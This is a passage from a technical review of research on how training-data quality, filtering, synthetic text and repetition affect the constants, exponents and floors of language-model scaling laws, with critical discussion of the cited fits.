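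That figure is a data multiplier, not an exponent. The results for textbook mixtures show a multiplier that changes with scale. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture with one third textbooks did worse than one trained on web text alone up to about 20 billion tokens, and better beyond that. A lower constant alone could not make the curves cross, so the exponent or the floor must also have changed. Kang and colleagues discuss only the floor, which was lower in their fits for nearly every dataset containing synthetic text than for web text alone.

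The fitted loss floors are uncertain. Even textbooks alone have a lower fitted floor than web text, which implies that they should eventually give a lower loss with a large enough model and enough data. This did not happen in the range tested. Fits to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4%, but extrapolating by a factor of two is a weak test of where the loss will level off.

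When models were trained on a fixed 50 billion tokens, the advantage of making textbooks one third of the data seemed to shrink as the models grew. Better data may therefore help small models more than large ones, which would make phi's success at 1.3 billion parameters a poor guide to how larger models would perform.

Using a larger model to rephrase training text didn't reliably improve the results. When Llama 3 models of three sizes rephrased the same web pages, the 8-billion-parameter model's text was better for training than the 3-billion model's, but the 70-billion model's text was no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse. The benefit of rephrasing, at least, doesn't seem to depend on passing on the abilities of a very large model.

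These results are evidence against treating textbook-style text as better data in general, but they don't contradict phi-1's scores. The textbooks GPT-3.5 wrote for phi-1 differ from Mistral-7B's, and textbooks can improve a model's Python while making it worse at predicting novels. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so the speed-up over a well-filtered web dataset may be smaller.

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, do report an exponent. They turned about 520,000 mathematical web documents into 7.4 million questions with answers, or 4.5 billion tokens, and fine-tuned Llama models on growing subsets. The error rate on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, followed

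L = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

where L is now the error rate and D_l represents what the model had already learned about the task in pretraining. An ordinary power law without D_l fitted poorly. The exponent β was 0.34 for the model with 1 billion parameters, and higher for those with 3 and 8 billion, which shared the same value.

These exponents aren't comparable with the β of a pretraining law, because they describe benchmark errors in models that could already do some mathematics. Qin and colleagues also didn't fit the same curve to problems written by people. Their result shows that synthetic mathematics improves a model predictably, but it doesn't show that the improvement is steeper than with natural data.

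The way the questions were written affected how long the gains lasted. Qin and colleagues used several methods to generate up to 300,000 questions from only 2,000 documents. Accuracy levelled off when they rephrased existing questions, but kept rising when they recombined concepts from the documents into new questions.

They also used their curves to predict that gains would diminish after about 300 billion tokens, 67 times more than they had trained on. The predicted accuracy at that point is 80.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81.6% for the 8-billion model. At 4 trillion tokens the order reverses, with 84.4% for the smaller model and 83.2% for the larger. A smaller model is unlikely to overtake a larger one from the same family on the same data, so the fitted floors are probably too uncertain to show where synthetic text stops helping.

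## Does quality change the exponent in large-scale pretraining?

The best evidence that quality moves only the constant comes from machine translation. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained English-to-German models on 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs. They drew 20 loss curves, each with ten dataset sizes. In the notation used for language models, their formula is

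L = B(1/D + C)^β

where D is in millions of sentence pairs and C reflects the model's limited capacity. While D is small, the loss falls roughly as B/D^β. Once 1/D is much smaller than C, more data hardly helps and only a larger model would.

ParaCrawl, a collection of about 750 million sentence pairs from the web, was filtered in two ways. Bicleaner, which scores whether two sentences are translations of each other, kept about 300 million pairs. The other method, which compares a model tuned on trusted text with one not tuned on it, kept half. A shared exponent of 0.278 fitted the scaling curves for the unfiltered data and both filtered sets well. The constant fell from 2.50 without filtering to 2.24 with the model comparison and 2.13 with Bicleaner.

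These constants correspond to data multipliers of 1.5 for the model comparison and 1.8 for Bicleaner. But Bicleaner keeps only 40 of every 100 pairs, and those 40 are equivalent to about 71 unfiltered pairs. A developer with enough compute to train on all 100 should therefore keep them all, even though the filtered pairs are better on average.

Random noise also did not change the exponent. Bansal and colleagues scrambled characters, deleted words and mismatched some of the sentence pairs, and a shared exponent of 0.296 still fitted the curves. But noise raised the loss at which the curves level off. For noise in the German sentences, the fitted constants put that loss at 1.98, compared with 0.87 for clean data, so more data could not make up for the noise at this model size.

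The exception was machine-written data from back-translation, in which a German-to-English model translates real German sentences to supply the English half of the training pairs. Training on these pairs lowered the exponent from about 0.28 to about 0.19, so data quality can change the exponent, at least for the worse. A larger back-translation model improved the constant but not the exponent. Bansal and colleagues point out that a back-translation model's errors are systematic. For example, a model that never saw text about animals will mistranslate every sentence about them.

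### A law with quality as a multiplier

Subramanyam and colleagues write the data term as B/(D^β·Q^γ), where Q is the quality score and γ is fitted. Because D^β·Q^γ equals (D·Q^(γ/β))^β, a dataset of size D and quality Q behaves like a clean one of size D·Q^(γ/β). The formula uses the same β for every Q by construction, so the multiplier Q^(γ/β) does not depend on D.

They tested it on translation and ordinary language modelling, with one small model for each. For each task, they trained on three dataset sizes at seven noise levels, with up to half of the examples corrupted, and ran each combination three times, for 63 runs per task. They corrupted an example by replacing half of its tokens with blanks (translation) or random tokens (language modelling).

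The fits gave γ = 0.17 and β = 0.25 for translation, and about 0.40 for both in language modelling. The multiplier is therefore Q^0.69 for translation and almost exactly Q for language modelling. With half the documents corrupted, the language-modelling data was worth half as much, as if the corrupted documents contributed nothing. A corrupted translation pair kept about a quarter of its value. Measured in data, the language-modelling result doesn't support Subramanyam and colleagues' view that a γ below 1 suggests models tolerate moderate corruption.

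The law fitted the runs well, but the runs test its main assumption only weakly. They used three dataset sizes, so a separate curve for each noise level, with its own constant, exponent and floor, could pass through all three average losses, leaving no data to check the curve against. The random tokens in these runs also differ from the spam, duplicates and boilerplate that web filters remove.

### What might set the exponent

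Theories of where the exponent comes from give some reason to expect quality to change it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict it from two measurements of the text:

1. The correlation between tokens n places apart fades as n^(−c). With D training tokens, the sampling noise in such correlations is about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect them only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2c)).
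2. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its minimum as n^(−g).

More data lets the model use a longer stretch of context, and the reducible loss falls as D^(−g/(2c)). This prediction assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. It closely matched the loss curves of small transformers trained on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles, with no parameter fitted to those curves. g was 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for Wikipedia.

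If this is right, better data raises the exponent when it makes distant context easier to detect, or makes uncertainty fall faster as the context gets longer. Replacing tokens at random weakens correlations by the same factor at every distance and leaves c unchanged, which may be why random noise has not changed the exponent. However, Cagnetta and colleagues compared two kinds of text rather than cleaner and dirtier versions of the same text.

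An older theory makes the exponent inversely proportional to the dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways examples vary. Ardalani and colleagues point out that removing garbled text might lower the dimension and raise the exponent, while removing duplicates might do the reverse. Another theory ties the exponent to Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. Ardalani and colleagues tested this on their filtered datasets and found a correlation of −0.005 between the Zipf exponent and β. Two datasets with Zipf exponents of 1.39 had β values of 0.18 and 0.24. The frequencies of longer phrases or concepts might still matter.

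### QualityPajama

The broadest test on language models is also by Ardalani and colleagues. Their suite, QualityPajama, has 23 datasets made from Common Crawl, 14 of them filtered and nine containing text that a language model rewrote. They trained more than 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using up to 40 billion tokens of filtered data, or up to 200 billion tokens in the rewriting experiments. Each run made a single pass over its data. They fitted the full scaling law separately for each dataset.

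These are the fitted data terms and floors as they added filters one after another. (Perplexity measures how poorly a reference language model predicts a text.)

| Filters applied | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity only | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive text also removed | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Badly formatted text also removed | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Exact duplicates also removed | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

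Filtering improved the constant by a factor of almost ten but made the exponent worse. With the fitted floors included, the deduplicated set has the lower predicted loss at every scale, because its floor is 0.3 nats lower. Without the floors, the lightly filtered set becomes better once D^0.07 exceeds 1,537/157, at about 1.4 × 10^14 tokens. That figure is very sensitive to rounding. Another graph gives the deduplicated exponent as 0.156, which could put the crossing anywhere from about 3 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^14 tokens.

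The constant and the exponent had a rank correlation of 0.96 across the 14 filtered datasets. Ardalani and colleagues see a real tension between the two, but a poorly determined fit would also produce this correlation. The runs mainly determine the curve's height near the middle of the tested range, at around two billion tokens. A fit that overestimates β by 0.07 must also raise B by a factor of (2 × 10^9)^0.07, or 4.5, to pass through the same losses. That could account for much of the 9.8-fold difference in B. The remaining factor of 2.2 is the gap between the two data terms at two billion tokens, so deduplication probably helped at the scales tested.

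The fitted values look odd. At two billion tokens, the data term for the lightly filtered set is 11.2 nats, close to the loss of 11.8 nats from guessing uniformly among the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Each training step used a million tokens, so the shortest runs had only about 100 steps. Their high losses may be due more to unfinished optimisation than to a shortage of data.

In an appendix, Ardalani and colleagues examined whether the shifts were artefacts of fitting. Across 299 pairings of training and test data, the standard formula gave a floor below 0.1 nats in 59% of cases, which they consider a failure of the fit. The deduplicated set's floor was 0.05, and a floor that is too low lowers the fitted exponent, so this may explain part of the drop from 0.23 to 0.16. They also report that removing exact duplicates, 17% of the data, made training 100 times more compute-efficient,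 but this figure is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the same floors.

They then refitted the law while pulling each floor towards an estimate based on word frequencies. This left only 3.3% of the floors below 0.1, and the filters still had visibly different exponents and constants. This refit is their best evidence that the shifts are real, but the estimate uses each training set's own word frequencies, so different datasets get different target floors by design. The ranking of filters by exponent also depended on the test text, with an average correlation of only 0.32 between rankings from different test sets.

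For the datasets with rewritten text, that correlation was 0.91, and the floors were a more plausible 1.4 to 1.5 nats. Unfiltered web text had B = 4,202 and β = 0.321, while a mixture with one third of the text rewritten as questions and answers had B = 4,791 and β = 0.341. From the data terms alone, the mixture's multiplier would grow from about 2.4 at a billion tokens to 3.2 at 100 billion. The gain in the exponent is modest, and text consisting only of questions and answers had a lower exponent, 0.291. Unfiltered web text also has a higher exponent than any filtered set in the table, although all of it comes from Common Crawl. The range of the runs and the fitted floor may therefore affect the measured exponent more than filtering does.

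### How repetition uses up good data

A filter can lose its advantage even if the exponent never changes, because it leaves less data to train on. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Their pool had 128 million image–caption pairs, and a popular filter kept the 10% whose images and captions matched best. When training covered 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool worked better.

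In their model, the exponent shrinks as the data is repeated. On the first pass, the error falls with exponent β, and after k repeats the exponent is β·(1/2)^(k/τ), where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. The best tenth of the pool started with an exponent of 0.18 and the fourth-best tenth with 0.10. After four passes, another pass over the best tenth was worth less than a first pass over the fourth-best. For ImageNet accuracy, their curves show that it is best to keep the top 10% of the pool for up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

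This law fixes the constant and lets the exponent vary with quality, whereas Subramanyam and colleagues did the reverse. Because each formula specifies in advance which term depends on quality, neither settles which term quality changes. Goyal and colleagues also used 12.8 million samples for every tenth of the pool, so their exponents describe the effect of training longer on a fixed set, not the effect of using a larger set. They warn that the parameters may differ for a pool 100 times the size. CLIP training compares each pair with many others, so a larger pool could also delay the crossover.

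### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset gives a language model the lowest loss when compute is unlimited. To find out, they varied model size and training length until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute. They compared their pool of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions, including one that removed only repetitive documents (keeping 45.3% of the tokens) and one that reproduced the RefinedWeb recipe (keeping 13%). They measured the average loss on three collections: general web text, educational web pages and synthetic text.

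For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered pool eventually beat training on any of the five filtered datasets. Larger models reached this crossover earlier in training. A 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on the pool than on data from the four milder filters. The strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline, left very little text, so it was also tested with 100 million tokens, several times its share, and the pool still beat it.

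This result can hold even if filtered text is better than the rest. If compute is plentiful and each kept token is worth m tokens of the pool, a filter that keeps a fraction f helps only if m is greater than 1/f. That threshold is 7.7 for the RefinedWeb recipe and 48 for DCLM-Baseline. In translation, the Bicleaner filter kept 40% of the pool, which put the threshold at 2.5, but m was 1.8.

Mohri and colleagues tested how much bad text a model could tolerate by adding two kinds of junk to the pool. The first, strings of made-up words, hurt small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The second was new web documents with their words in random order. A 330-million-parameter model trained for more than about 11 billion tokens did better with the shuffled documents than without them, unless there was eight times as much shuffled text as text in the original pool. A shuffled sentence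 about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". The model's predictions of the first token in a document got worse, because no earlier text showed whether the document was shuffled.

They suggest that a large model can process junk in separate parts of the network, where it doesn't interfere with the rest. Text that looks reliable but is false would be more harmful. A small search of Common Crawl for material on four academic subjects found at least ten times as many documents that supported the correct answers as documents that contradicted them.

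For a fixed model size, larger pools took more passes to beat the RefinedWeb recipe. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating from these crossovers, Mohri and colleagues project that a 240-trillion-token Common Crawl pool would beat RefinedWeb at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. The largest training runs they cite used about 5 × 10^26, which is 2,000 times less, but they also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10^29 by 2030.

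They made the projection in two ways, assuming either four passes over the data or 600 training tokens per parameter. At 10^30 operations, four passes would imply a model of about 170 trillion parameters, while the 600-to-1 ratio would imply about 17 trillion parameters and about 40 passes. Both methods give the same compute, but both extrapolate from a 15-fold range of pool sizes by a further factor of 24,000. Developers with today's budgets still have good reason to filter.

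Mohri and colleagues list other limits. They trained only standard dense transformers, and they did not change the data mix during training or fine-tune the models afterwards. The full Common Crawl contains more duplicates than a small sample does, and a growing share of its text is AI-generated. Adding synthetic data could move the crossover to higher compute, or it could eliminate the reason to include junk if junk helps mainly by preventing overfitting.

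### Repeating the filtered data

An earlier paper, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025), supports strict filtering. It compared RefinedWeb with DCLM-Baseline, which keeps the best tenth of its documents. For the same total number of training tokens, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave higher average accuracy on 22 tasks than one pass over the RefinedWeb set, which was ten times larger.

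The result depended on increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small and discourages memorisation. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters and 252 billion training tokens, ten passes scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. A single pass over fresh DCLM-Baseline text scored 0.550, so repetition still lowered the score.

This counters the claim that repetition quickly ruins filtered data, but it doesn't contradict Mohri and colleagues. They also tuned weight decay, and their strictest filter lost after hundreds of passes, not ten. Fang and colleagues expect the same reversal. They write that if data is much scarcer than compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb will probably beat many over DCLM-Baseline.

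They also tried a compromise in which the number of times a document appears depends on its quality score. They built training sets of 138 billion tokens from a pool of 280 billion. Training on up to five copies of the best documents and fewer copies of weaker ones gave a score of 41.2 on the same tasks, compared with 40.4 for training on only the top documents. The gain is small, but the method lets a developer add weaker text gradually as the compute budget grows.
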